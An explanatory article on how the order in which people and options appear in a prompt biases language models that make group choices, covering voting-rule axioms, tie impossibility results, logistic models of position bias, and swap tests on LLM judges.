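# How the order of people and options affects group choices made by language models

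## What a language model does when it chooses for a group

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the wishes of several people into one choice for all of them. Hiring committees, electorates and friends deciding where to eat all do it. The usual tool is a voting rule, a fixed procedure for counting votes, and mathematicians have studied such rules since the 18th century. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same job from a written description of what everybody wants. The description has to present the people and the options in some order, and that order can affect the model's choice.

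Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, want to have dinner together. Each rates three restaurants from 0 to 10. Ana pastes the ratings into a chatbot and asks where they should go.

| | Noodle bar | Pizzeria | Curry house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The chatbot recommends one restaurant, say the pizzeria, and gives reasons in a sentence or two. Researchers call the three restaurants the options and the full set of ratings the profile. The aggregator is whatever turns the profile into one group choice, whether a counting procedure or a language model.

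### What a fixed rule does with the ratings

The ratings alone do not settle where the friends should eat. Four common rules treat them as follows:

- Plurality counts first places only, and the noodle bar wins by two to one.
- The Borda count gives points by rank (here two for a first place, one for a second, none for a third), and the noodle bar wins with 4 points against 3 and 2.
- Highest sum adds up the ratings, and the pizzeria wins with 20 against 19 for the noodle bar and 18 for the curry house.
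- Highest minimum compares the lowest rating that each option received, and the curry house wins with 5 against 4 and 1.

Each restaurant therefore wins under at least one reasonable rule. Plurality and Borda agree on this profile, but they often choose different winners. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, candidate A wins under plurality with eight first places, but the other 13 voters all rank A last, and the Borda count elects B by 44 points to A's 24. Researchers who build group recommenders, programs that suggest a film or a restaurant to several people at once, call the highest-sum rule "additive utilitarian" and the highest-minimum rule "least misery".

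None of the four rules depends on the order of the table's rows or columns. A program that applies highest sum adds up each restaurant's ratings. It gets 19 for the noodle bar whether it adds 9, 9 and 1 or starts with Chloe's 1. If Ana moves the pizzeria to the first column, its total is still 20. Order doesn't affect counting first places or finding a minimum either.

Order can still affect the result of a fixed rule in some cases. When two options tie for first, a program that keeps the first best option it finds will pick whichever is higher in the list. Ties are common with ratings. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), where random groups of two to eight people rated up to 50 items, the fixed rules returned 2.87 winners on average. Some rules also use order on purpose. One of the six in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lets the members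 pick items in turn, so somebody has to go first. In all these cases, anyone who reads the rule can find the part that depends on order and change it.

### What a language model does instead

A language model processes the text a person sends, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software then draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software adds the drawn token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

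The model handles Ana's question in the same steps. After the ratings, it might put a probability of 0.90 on an answer that begins with the pizzeria, 0.07 on the noodle bar and 0.03 on the curry house (invented figures). The procedure has no built-in step that totals a column. The model may well give the same answer as totalling would, and current models do this reliably when the prompt names a rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) told three models to apply highest sum or highest minimum to two people's ratings, and the models found the right winner in all 1,500 trials.

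But a prompt need not name a rule, and Ana's doesn't. That freedom is a large part of the appeal. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, point out that a model can work from remarks such as "I loved the plot but hated the violence", which a program that only adds up ratings can't use. However, the choice of rule then goes unstated. When Du's prompts left the rule open and the two rules disagreed, the models still named a single option in 93 to 98% of cases. The reasons that models give for a recommendation don't reliably identify the rule either. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, found that most of the smaller models they tested chose much as the highest-sum rule would, but many of the explanations cited "popularity" without defining it.

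Sampling also means that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. With the invented probabilities above, two independent runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03²), or about 18%, even though the model strongly favours the pizzeria. In Du's measurements, running the identical prompt again changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. Setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, reduces the variation but does not remove it in practice. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause of the remaining variation is server load. The number of requests that a server handles together affects the order in which it adds decimals, and therefore the rounding.

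A model's choice can change when the same request is rerun, so measuring the effect of order requires comparing two rates. The repeat baseline is the share of cases in which a rerun changes the choice, and the flip rate is the share in which reordering changes it. A flip rate of 20% is little evidence of an order effect if the repeat baseline is 18%, but much stronger evidence if the baseline is near zero. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), GPT-6 Luna always gave the same answer when a request was re-sent, but shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average. The test used multiple-choice benchmark questions, so this figure concerns option order and does not involve a group of people.

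A fixed rule that sums the ratings gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model receives them as a sequence. Two prompts that list the same ratings in different orders are therefore different inputs. The model computes an output distribution for each, and the two distributions may differ.

### The kinds of order

Ana can arrange the same nine ratings in many ways. Voter order is the sequence in which the people and their preferences appear, for instance Chloe, Ben, Ana. Option order is the sequence of the restaurants. With three people and three restaurants, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of voter order and option order. With eight people and ten restaurants, there are about 146 billion, so an experiment can test only a sample.

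The order of the ratings within the table can also make a large difference for a small model. Ana has to write the table as a line of text to put it into a prompt, and she can go person by person ("Ana: noodle bar 9, pizzeria 8, curry house 6") or restaurant by restaurant ("Noodle bar: Ana 9, Ben 9, Chloe 1"). Ana is still the first person and the noodle bar the first restaurant in both versions, but the second puts the three numbers that make up a total side by side. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot and colleagues gave Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, groups with 100 ratings and a stated rule. It found a correct winner in 74% of cases when the ratings were grouped by item and 59% when they were grouped by person.

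Rankings require more care than ratings because the order of a ranking expresses the preference. If Chloe writes "curry house, pizzeria, noodle bar" from best to worst, shuffling her list changes her vote. An experimenter may move her whole ballot up or down among the other ballots, and may reorder a separate list of the restaurants on offer, but has to keep the order within her ballot the same.

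Prompts often label the options A, B and C, or the people User 1 and User 2, and a model can be more likely to choose one label whatever it stands for. This label effect is easy to mistake for an effect of position, because A nearly always comes first. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives a clear example from a set of questions about social stereotypes. Laya, a model built to pick an answer from a list, chose A with probability 0.83 when A stood for "poor people", and with probability 0.84 when the answers were swapped so that A stood for "rich people". Laya's answer depended on the arrangement, but the result cannot show whether the letter or the position was responsible, because A came first both times. Labeling the first answer B and the second A would show which of the two the choice follows. Not every model has this dependence, at least for options. Von, another model in the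 same comparison, scores options in a way that ignores their order, and none of its answers changed.

### Position bias, primacy and recency

Position bias is a systematic tendency to favour whatever is at a certain place in the prompt. Psychologists call a bias towards what comes first primacy, and a bias towards what comes last recency. Both can apply to options or to people. In Ana's table, primacy among options would help the noodle bar because it is listed first. Primacy among people would also help it, because Ana likes the noodle bar and her ratings would get more weight than Chloe's. If the chatbot recommends the noodle bar, that one answer doesn't show whether the cause was primacy among options, primacy among people or a plain majority count.

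Changing the order of only the people or only the restaurants can help separate a bias towards the first person from a bias towards the first restaurant. Suppose Ana puts Chloe's row at the top and leaves the columns as they are. A bias towards the first person should now favour the curry house, Chloe's favourite, while a bias towards the first restaurant should still favour the noodle bar. Most published experiments reorder options, and their results do not necessarily apply to the order of people.

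The word "systematic" in the definition separates position bias from instability. An unstable model's choices change when the order changes but don't lean towards any particular position, so over many dinners its lapses will tend to affect everyone. A model with a position bias favours the same position every time, and it also favours the same person if that person keeps getting that position.

### Where the order comes from

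The order of people in a prompt usually depends on how the prompt was put together, not on chance. An app that keeps group members in a database may list them by sign-up date, which puts the group's founder first in every request. An alphabetical list puts Ana ahead of Chloe in every group they share. In a group chat with a chatbot, the prompt may follow the conversation, so whoever typed first comes first. Someone who writes the prompt by hand may well begin with their own wishes. Du's example profile also puts the person asking first, with their ratings in the top row, under "You", and the second person's ratings below, under "Other".

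The options may be listed in the order people suggested them, alphabetically, or as they appeared on a search page that sorts restaurants by distance, popularity or payment. The company that runs the service can also decide which restaurant comes first if it puts the list in the system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as text that the software silently places before anything the user writes.

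Primacy favours founding members, people with names early in the alphabet, fast typists and the author of the prompt, while recency favours latecomers. An advantage from a sign-up date or surname lasts, but the order of a conversation changes from one evening to the next. Lubos and colleagues note that in recruitment or funding decisions people sometimes withhold or distort their preferences to steer the group. Order bias gives them a way to steer it without lying. Under primacy, Chloe can report her true ratings and make sure they go in first. Ana and Ben, who see only the recommendation, would have no reason to suspect anything.

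Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, calls the equal treatment of all voters anonymity and the equal treatment of all options neutrality. Under anonymity, the recommendation would stay the same if Ana and Chloe exchanged their ratings. Under neutrality, if the noodle bar and the curry house changed places in everyone's ratings, they would change places in the outcome too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists both among the conditions that, taken together, only majority rule meets when there are two options.

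## What anonymity and neutrality require, and how order breaks them

A fixed voting rule is a function f that assigns one outcome to each profile, so f(P) is the option the rule chooses for profile P. Anonymity and neutrality each relate f(P) to the outcome for a second profile, made by rearranging P.

### The conditions for a fixed rule

A rule is anonymous if exchanging the same ballots among the people never changes the result, so that f(P′) = f(P) for every profile P and every such rearrangement P′. An anonymous rule therefore needs only a count of how many people cast each ballot. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) calls this count the histogram of the profile. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which works with judgments about self-driving cars from 1.3 million people, uses the share of voters who hold each ranking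 for the same purpose.

A rule f is neutral if exchanging the names of two options on every ballot also exchanges them in the outcome. If t stands for the exchange and P for the profile, this means f(t(P)) = t(f(P)). For example, if two friends prefer the noodle bar to the pizzeria and a third prefers the pizzeria, majority rule picks the noodle bar. After the exchange, two friends prefer the pizzeria, so majority rule picks that instead. An aggregator that recommended the noodle bar both times would fail neutrality. Anonymity, by contrast, requires the outcome to stay the same when the voters exchange ballots.

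Some groups don't want full equality. In *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, Bubboloni and Gori (2015) give the example of a committee with a president. They put the president in one subcommittee and the other members in another, and require equal influence only within each. The members of such a committee have agreed to the inequality and can write it down. But a prompt that happens to begin with Ana can give her as much influence as a president, even though nobody decided she should have it.

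### The conditions for a language model

A model's output can depend on more than the profile. Write M(x | P, v, o) for the probability that the model chooses option x when the prompt lists the people in order v and the options in order o. If two voter orders give different probabilities for the same P, the profile alone does not determine the output, and there is no single f(P) to test. A developer can get one by adding a listing convention, for example people by sign-up date and options by alphabet. With v and o fixed in this way, the two conditions become:

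- Anonymity: M(x | P′, v, o) = M(x | P, v, o) for every option x, where P′ exchanges ballots between people.
- Neutrality: M(t(x) | t(P), v, o) = M(x | P, v, o) for every option x, where t exchanges the names of options.

A small example shows what happens to anonymity. Three people rate two options.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 |
| Cal | 3 | 7 |

With equal weights, Y wins 16 to 15. Suppose an aggregator instead gives the first-listed person's ratings 1.5 times the weight of the others', as a crude stand-in for primacy among people. With Ana first, X gets 13.5 + 3 + 3 = 19.5 and Y gets 3 + 7 + 7 = 17, so X wins. With Ben or Cal first, Y wins 19.5 to 16.5. Ana comes first in two of the six possible voter orders, so X wins in two orders and Y wins in four.

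A much smaller extra weight, such as 15%, would also be enough. If the first person counts w times and Ana is first, X gets 9w + 6 points and Y gets 2w + 14, so X wins when w exceeds 8/7. In general, going first adds w − 1 times that person's own difference between the two options, and this changes the winner only if it exceeds the other option's lead. At w = 1.5, putting Ana first gives X a net gain of 3.5 points over Y. If Y had led by four points, no reordering would have changed the winner at that weight.

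Suppose the developer lists people alphabetically, so that Ana always comes first and X wins. If Ana and Ben exchange ballots, the histogram doesn't change, but the first line of the prompt becomes X 3, Y 7, and Y wins. The rule "list alphabetically, then ask the model" is therefore not anonymous. Ordering people by sign-up date, typing speed, or any other fact outside their ratings fails in the same way. As long as the model ignores names, exchanging ballots under a fixed listing has the same effect as reordering the people, so a model that is sensitive to voter order must violate anonymity at some profile. A parallel argument shows that sensitivity to option order leads to a violation of neutrality.

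A developer might try to avoid the problem by deleting the names and sorting the ballots by their content, say with the highest rating for X first. This secures anonymity, because it no longer matters who cast which ballot, but it doesn't secure neutrality. Ana's ballot goes first, and X wins. If the developer then exchanges X and Y on all three ballots, neutrality requires Y to win. But one of the two ballots that now rate X at 7 goes first, and X wins again, by 19.5 to 16.5.

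Sorting people by their highest rating for any option would satisfy both conditions in this example. But it would also give the extra weight to anyone willing to rate an option 10, and it doesn't determine the order when two different ballots have the same top rating.

### Moving a person and exchanging ballots

Experimenters can rearrange the people in a prompt in several ways that look much alike.

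| Prompt | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana: X 9, Y 2 | Ben: X 3, Y 7 | Cal: X 3, Y 7 |
| Whole blocks moved | Ben: X 3, Y 7 | Ana: X 9, Y 2 | Cal: X 3, Y 7 |
| Ballots exchanged | Ana: X 3, Y 7 | Ben: X 9, Y 2 | Cal: X 3, Y 7 |
| Names exchanged | Ben: X 9, Y 2 | Ana: X 3, Y 7 | Cal: X 3, Y 7 |

Moving whole blocks keeps each name with its ballot, so a systematic change in the answer can come only from position. Exchanging the ballots is the literal test of anonymity, but it puts Ana's old ballot both on a new line and under a new name, and a model might respond to either change. If a model gives extra weight to whoever is called Ana, moving the blocks has no effect and exchanging the ballots turns X into Y. If it gives extra weight to the first line, both rearrangements turn X into Y. Exchanging only the names also distinguishes the two models, because it changes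 the answer only for the model that favors Ana.

Even if exchanging two voters' ballots doesn't change the model's choice, line order and names may still affect it, because an advantage for the first line could cancel a disadvantage for the name Ana. Position and label effects can cancel for options too. Exchanging the ratings of X and Y on every ballot tests neutrality, while moving X's label together with all its ratings isolates the effect of position.

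### An advantage for the first option

Language models return probabilities, so a bias usually makes an answer more or less likely without fixing it. A common way to describe this uses the logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Let d be the strength of the case for option A over option B in the profile, and b the push that an option gets from standing first. Then

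P(choose A) = logistic(d + b) when A is first, and logistic(d − b) when A is second.

With d = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the model chooses A 77% of the time when A is first and 40% when A is second. Without any bias, it would choose A 60% of the time in both orders.

We can check neutrality by keeping A first and swapping A and B on all the ballots, which changes d to −0.4. The model chose B with probability 23% before the swap, so a neutral model would now choose A with probability 23%. Instead, this model chooses A with probability 60%.

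The same bias has less effect when the group's preference is clearer. With b held at 0.8:

| Case for A (d) | A first | A second | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| 0.4 | 77% | 40% | 37 |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 31 |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 17 |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

If the software always takes the more probable answer, reordering reverses the choice whenever d lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and never outside that range. The same model can therefore have very different flip rates on close profiles and lopsided ones, so a flip rate means little without knowing how close the cases were.

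### Ties, where something has to be arbitrary

At d = 0 the profile gives no reason to prefer either option. Suppose that only Ana and Ben vote, and that Ana ranks X above Y and Ben ranks Y above X. A deterministic rule with a single winner must pick one option, say X. If both voters swap X and Y on their ballots, neutrality requires the winner to become Y. But the same profile results if Ana and Ben exchange ballots, so anonymity requires the winner to remain X. No such rule can therefore satisfy both conditions. Xia gives this proof and remarks that people often treat it as folklore because it is so short. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the result to introduce students to impossibility theorems.

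The extent of the problem depends on the numbers of people and options. The economist Hervé Moulin found the exact condition, and *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) states it in two versions. Let n people each rank m options without ties.

- An anonymous and neutral rule that always names one winner exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n greater than 1 (the same divisor may occur more than once).
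- If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never picks an option when everybody prefers some particular other option, it exists if and only if n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m.

| People (n) | Options (m) | Anonymous, neutral, one winner | Efficient as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | impossible (2 = 2) | impossible |
| 2 | 3 | possible | impossible |
| 3 | 2 | possible | possible |
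| 3 | 3 | impossible (3 = 3) | impossible |
| 5 | 4 | possible | possible |
| 6 | 5 | impossible (5 = 2 + 3) | impossible |

An example with two friends and three options shows why efficiency matters. One friend ranks the noodle bar first, the pizzeria second and the curry house last. The other ranks the pizzeria first, the noodle bar second and the curry house last. Swapping the noodle bar and the pizzeria on both ballots gives the same pair of ballots, so a rule that picked either would lead to the contradiction above. Only the curry house can be chosen without violating anonymity or neutrality, but both friends like it least.

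Divisors matter because renaming the options can leave a profile with the same ballots, held by different people. With six people and five options, the options can be split into a pair and a trio. The first ballot can be anything, and each further ballot is made from the previous one by swapping the pair and moving the trio round by one step. After six steps the first ballot returns, because 2 and 3 both divide 6. Applying one more step to all six ballots therefore gives the same six ballots among different people, so anonymity requires the winner to stay the same. But the step renames every option, so neutrality requires the winner to change. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves the full condition by grouping the options that such renamings can turn into one another.

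Majority rule among three people with two options is both anonymous and neutral, so Noothigattu and colleagues' claim, in a footnote, that no single-winner function is both is too broad. Their claim does hold for ratings. If everybody gives every restaurant a 5, the restaurants are interchangeable, whatever the size of the group.

An aggregator facing a symmetric profile must therefore report a tie or use something from outside the profile to break it. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) lists coin flips, alphabetical order and pre-tournament seedings as examples. Its main result splits any reasonable tie-breaking rule into a part that the data determine and an arbitrary completion for cases the data leave open. Bubboloni and Gori describe two standard completions. One breaks ties with a fixed ranking of the options, which violates neutrality, and the other uses the preferences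 of one appointed person, which violates anonymity. The order of a prompt can supply both, with the option list as the fixed ranking and the first-listed person as the appointee.

Order dependence is therefore a fault in a single answer only when the profile is not symmetric. The profile with Ana's 9 and 2 is not symmetric, because swapping X and Y never reproduces it, however the people are reordered. An aggregator can therefore answer without using the order of the lines.

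Two options can tie under a particular rule even when the profile is not symmetric. Suppose one person rates X at 10 and Y at 6, and another rates X at 2 and Y at 6. The sums tie at 12, but the lowest rating is 2 for X and 6 for Y, so an aggregator can choose Y without using the order of the people or options. Xia shows that for rankings and committee elections, every anonymous and neutral rule has a "most equitable" tie-breaking method, which preserves anonymity and neutrality at every profile where any tie-breaking method could.

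A model that samples its answers can also give tied options equal probabilities, which meets both conditions even for Ana and Ben's opposite rankings. The biased model above instead chooses the first option 69% of the time at d = 0. No single one of these answers is wrong, but over a year of dinners, the option the app lists first wins about two ties in three.

### Drawing the order at random

One remedy is to shuffle the people before every request. Ana, Ben and Cal then each have a 1/3 chance of coming first, so in the weighted example X wins with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3. These probabilities depend only on the histogram, so the procedure, including the shuffle, is anonymous. Shuffling the options as well makes it neutral. Both results assume that the names and labels themselves have no effect.

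But the group eats only one dinner. If the shuffle puts Ana first, they get X, even though Y wins with equal weights and under four of the six orders. Ben and Cal had a fair chance before the draw, but they can reasonably complain after it because the ratings had already settled the question. They would have no such complaint if the options were truly tied. Economists call these two standpoints *ex ante* (before the draw) and *ex post* (after it).

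*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) makes the same objection to random order in ordinary elections. Unlike in a prompt, the voters themselves see the options one after another, and the first one influences which others they approve. In the paper's example, five voters all see option a before option b. Two approve only a and three approve both, so a wins by five approvals to three. Changing the order can reverse the result without any change in the voters' underlying preferences. Randomising the order protects the outcome on average, but a group may want protection in each vote. The paper also proves that only voting rules that ignore the votes can provide this protection in the most demanding sense. The theorem applies to ballots that order has already distorted, so it does not rule out an order-free choice by a language model, which receives ballots that were fixed before anyone wrote the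 prompt.

Research on dividing goods has studied most closely how much a person's place in the order may matter. Mahara, Mizutani and colleagues (2024), in *Position Fair Mechanisms Allocating Indivisible Goods*, start from the round-robin procedure, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. They call a procedure position envy-free if nobody would get a bundle they value more under another order. This condition must hold whichever order is used, so each person must value their bundle equally under all orders. That is impossible even when just two people want a single item.

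A weaker condition, "position envy-freeness up to one good", requires that any advantage from a better place disappear once the best item is removed from the better bundle. Round-robin meets this condition for two or three people but can fail it for four. In the paper's example with five items, suppose the wanted items are worth 3, 2 and 1. One person gets the items worth 3 and 2 when picking first, but only the item worth 1 when picking last. Removing the 3 still leaves a 2, which is more than 1. With enough rounds, the number of items that must be removed grows with the group and is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of people, rounded down.

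Mahara and colleagues also built a procedure that passes for any number of people. In each round, it assigns everyone one item at once, using a matching that favours each person's higher-ranked items and breaks ties by item number. The same set of items therefore leaves the pool in each round whatever the order of the people, and order can affect only who gets which of those items. Nobody prefers their second-round item under one order to their first-round item under another, so a person's place in the order never makes a difference of more than one item.

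Everyone shares one outcome in a group choice, so there is nothing to take away. Ana rates the chosen option 9 if she comes first and 2 if she doesn't. When nobody is indifferent between X and Y, position envy-freeness requires the same choice under every order. An aggregator can meet this requirement by collecting the answers for all orders and then choosing once. Here, Y wins by four orders to two. This method takes six requests for three people and 40,320 for eight.

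### Measuring the effect of order

Researchers use several measures of order effects besides the flip rate, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Position consistency is the share of cases in which the choice stays the same after reordering. In a test with two orders, it equals 100% minus the flip rate. The share of first-position choices is how often the model picks whatever is listed first. If every option appears equally often in every position, an unbiased model picks the first of m options 1/m of the time, or half the time when there are two.

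The logistic example shows how these behave when the model samples its answers. Here the repeat baseline, which is how often the answer changes when an identical prompt is rerun, is averaged over the two orders.

| Model and case | Repeat baseline | Flip rate | Position consistency | First-position choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, close case (b = 0, d = 0.4) | 48% | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Bias, close case (b = 0.8, d = 0.4) | 42% | 55% | 45% | 68% |
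| Bias, clear case (b = 0.8, d = 3) | 11% | 12% | 88% | 54% |

In the close case, the unbiased model changes its answer in 48% of swaps, the same as its repeat baseline. The biased model changes its answer in 55% of swaps, which is only 7 points more than the unbiased model but 13 points above its own repeat baseline.

Even that difference understates the bias. For two options, the flip rate minus the repeat baseline equals the square of the gap between the probabilities of choosing a given option in each order. A gap of 37 points (0.37) gives a difference of about 14 points, and a gap of 8 points gives less than 1. An experimenter who can do many runs does better to estimate the probability of each choice in each order and compare those probabilities.

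Testing more orders makes the problem worse if a case counts as consistent only when all the answers agree. The unbiased model in the first row would give the same answer across six orders only about 5% of the time.

The share of first-position choices is less sensitive to sampling noise, but it can miss order effects that cancel out. A model that favours the first option in half of the cases and the last in the other half scores 50%. Ozkes and Sanver study a condition with a similar limitation, consequential neutrality, which requires only that every option win at the same number of profiles. A rule can meet this condition and still pick the same winner before and after two options exchange places, so balanced totals do not establish neutrality.

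If the aggregator returns a whole ranking, a flip rate for the winner misses changes lower down. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau measures stability when it is computed between a model's rankings before and after a shuffle, and it needs a repeat baseline like any other stability measure. It can also measure bias if it is computed between the model's ranking and the order of the list in the prompt, then averaged over many random shuffles. An unbiased model should score about 0.

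The first-position measure has to be adapted for the order of people, because the model does not choose among them. The natural substitute is how often the first-listed person's favourite wins. Its unbiased value depends on the profile and is usually not one in three, even for a group of three. With equal weights, Y wins under all six orders of Ana, Ben and Cal, and Y is the first person's favourite in four of them, so the unbiased value is 67%. With the extra weight for the first line, the first person's favourite wins 100% of the time. The experimenter has to work out the unbiased value from the profiles before interpreting the observed one.

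## Swap tests on language models that judge two options

Chatbot developers often need to know which of two answers is better. Paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers ask another language model to do it, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The prompt lists the judge's options in some order, and an experimenter can collect thousands of verdicts cheaply. Much of the evidence on position bias among options comes from such judges.

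### How a swap test works

The prompt usually contains instructions, then a question or source text, then the two candidate answers under headings such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge names the better one or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. For a swap test, the experimenter sends the prompt again with the two answers exchanged, and then translates both verdicts back, because "A" refers to a different answer each time. With two summaries of a news article, X and Y, and leaving ties aside, there are four possible results:

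| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| first (X) | second (X) | X wins in both orders |
| second (Y) | first (Y) | Y wins in both orders |
| first (X) | first (Y) | the first position wins |
| second (Y) | second (X) | the second position wins |

A judge that always picks the first summary produces the third row for every pair. Its position consistency is 0%, and its share of first-position choices is 100%. But X and Y each win half of the verdicts, as they would if a fair judge found them equally good, so the totals alone don't show the bias. If the judge sees each pair only once, with X first, the error is worse because X wins every time and seems far better than Y.

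In the logistic model from the previous section, the log-odds of choosing X are d + b when X is first and d − b when it is second, where d is the strength of the case for X and b is the effect of being first. If X is always first, we can measure only d + b, so we can't tell a strong case for X from a strong bias toward the first option. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this for a version of the model that also allows ties. They also show that collecting more verdicts in a single order doesn't help, because raising b and lowering every d by the same amount leaves the log-odds unchanged.

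Researchers can sometimes detect the bias without repeating a pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for this in *DIAL*. For example, a judge could compare X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, with the first-named text always shown first. When the three log-odds are added, each text's quality is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only 3b. A judge that always picks the first text would rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

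The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish bias from noise. Suppose an unbiased judge comparing a close pair chooses X with probability p on each run. It picks the first position in both orders with probability p(1 − p), and the second position in both orders with the same probability, so over many pairs its reversals should split about evenly. In the logistic model, a bias changes the ratio of first-position to second-position reversals to e^(2b), regardless of d. At b = 0.8 the ratio is about five to one. A very uneven split is therefore evidence of bias even when a study reports no repeat baseline.

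### Early judges favoured the first answer

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early swap tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They used the opening questions from the 80 conversations in MT-Bench, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and three models then compared the two answers in both orders.

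| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 60 of the 80 pairs (75%) and the second in none. Even GPT-4, the steadiest of the three models, favoured the first in 24 pairs and the second in 4. Random wavering is very unlikely to produce splits this uneven.

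However, these pairs were unusually close. Both answers came from the same model, and Zheng and colleagues note that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. The percentages would probably be lower for answers of clearly different quality. When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie. The logistic model with no tie option would predict the largest position effect in this case, so allowing ties can protect against position bias when the answers are obviously equal.

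Zheng and colleagues also changed the names of the two assistants in the prompt, to separate the effect of position from that of the name. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and it favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 hardly changed (66.2% consistent, with 28.7% favouring the first answer), so the names do not explain its bias.

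Lee and colleagues at Google used judges to produce training data for a chatbot. A judge compared two candidate responses, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the kind of response the judge preferred. They took the judge's preference from the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than from a written verdict. This suits a swap test because one request per order shows how far the preference moves, without the noise of sampling a single answer. The researchers found position bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones, and averaged the probabilities from both orders before training.

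### Several recent judges favour the second answer

Zhang and colleagues tested three newer models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. They drew 1,000 pairs of summaries and asked each judge to reply with only A, B, or C for a tie. They set the temperature to zero to limit sampling noise. The table shows how the verdicts changed when the summaries were swapped.

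| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | First position both times | Second position both times | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column presumably contains pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zhang and colleagues' table gives no overall totals, but if it covers all 1,000 pairs, swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 91% of cases, GPT-4o-mini's in 33% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 14%. When their verdicts reversed, all three judges favoured the later summary, the opposite of the 2023 pattern.

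On the scale of b, Zhang and colleagues' estimates correspond to about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a minus sign means an advantage for the second position. GPT-4o-mini's bias makes the worse summary the likelier choice in one of the two orders if the model would choose the better one less than about 76% of the time without the bias. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that threshold is 99%. The reversals give a similar estimate for GPT-4o-mini, since a ratio of 273 to 27, or about ten to one, implies a b of about −1.2. The same calculation gives only −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it depends on a single first-position reversal, so neither figure for that model is precise.

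DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to have a weak preference for the second position, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively position-invariant because the plausible range for its bias includes zero. Its 106 reversals split 68 to 38, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries. That calculation overstates the evidence for a bias because it treats the pairs as independent, when many share an article or a summary, but a small bias is still the more natural reading.

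Two features of the prompt limit what we can conclude from these results. The first summary was always labelled "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so a preference for the letter B would look the same as a preference for the second position. Claude-v1's behaviour in 2023 shows that a preference for a letter is a realistic possibility. The judges also had to reply with one letter and no explanation, and a judge that writes out a comparison first might behave differently.

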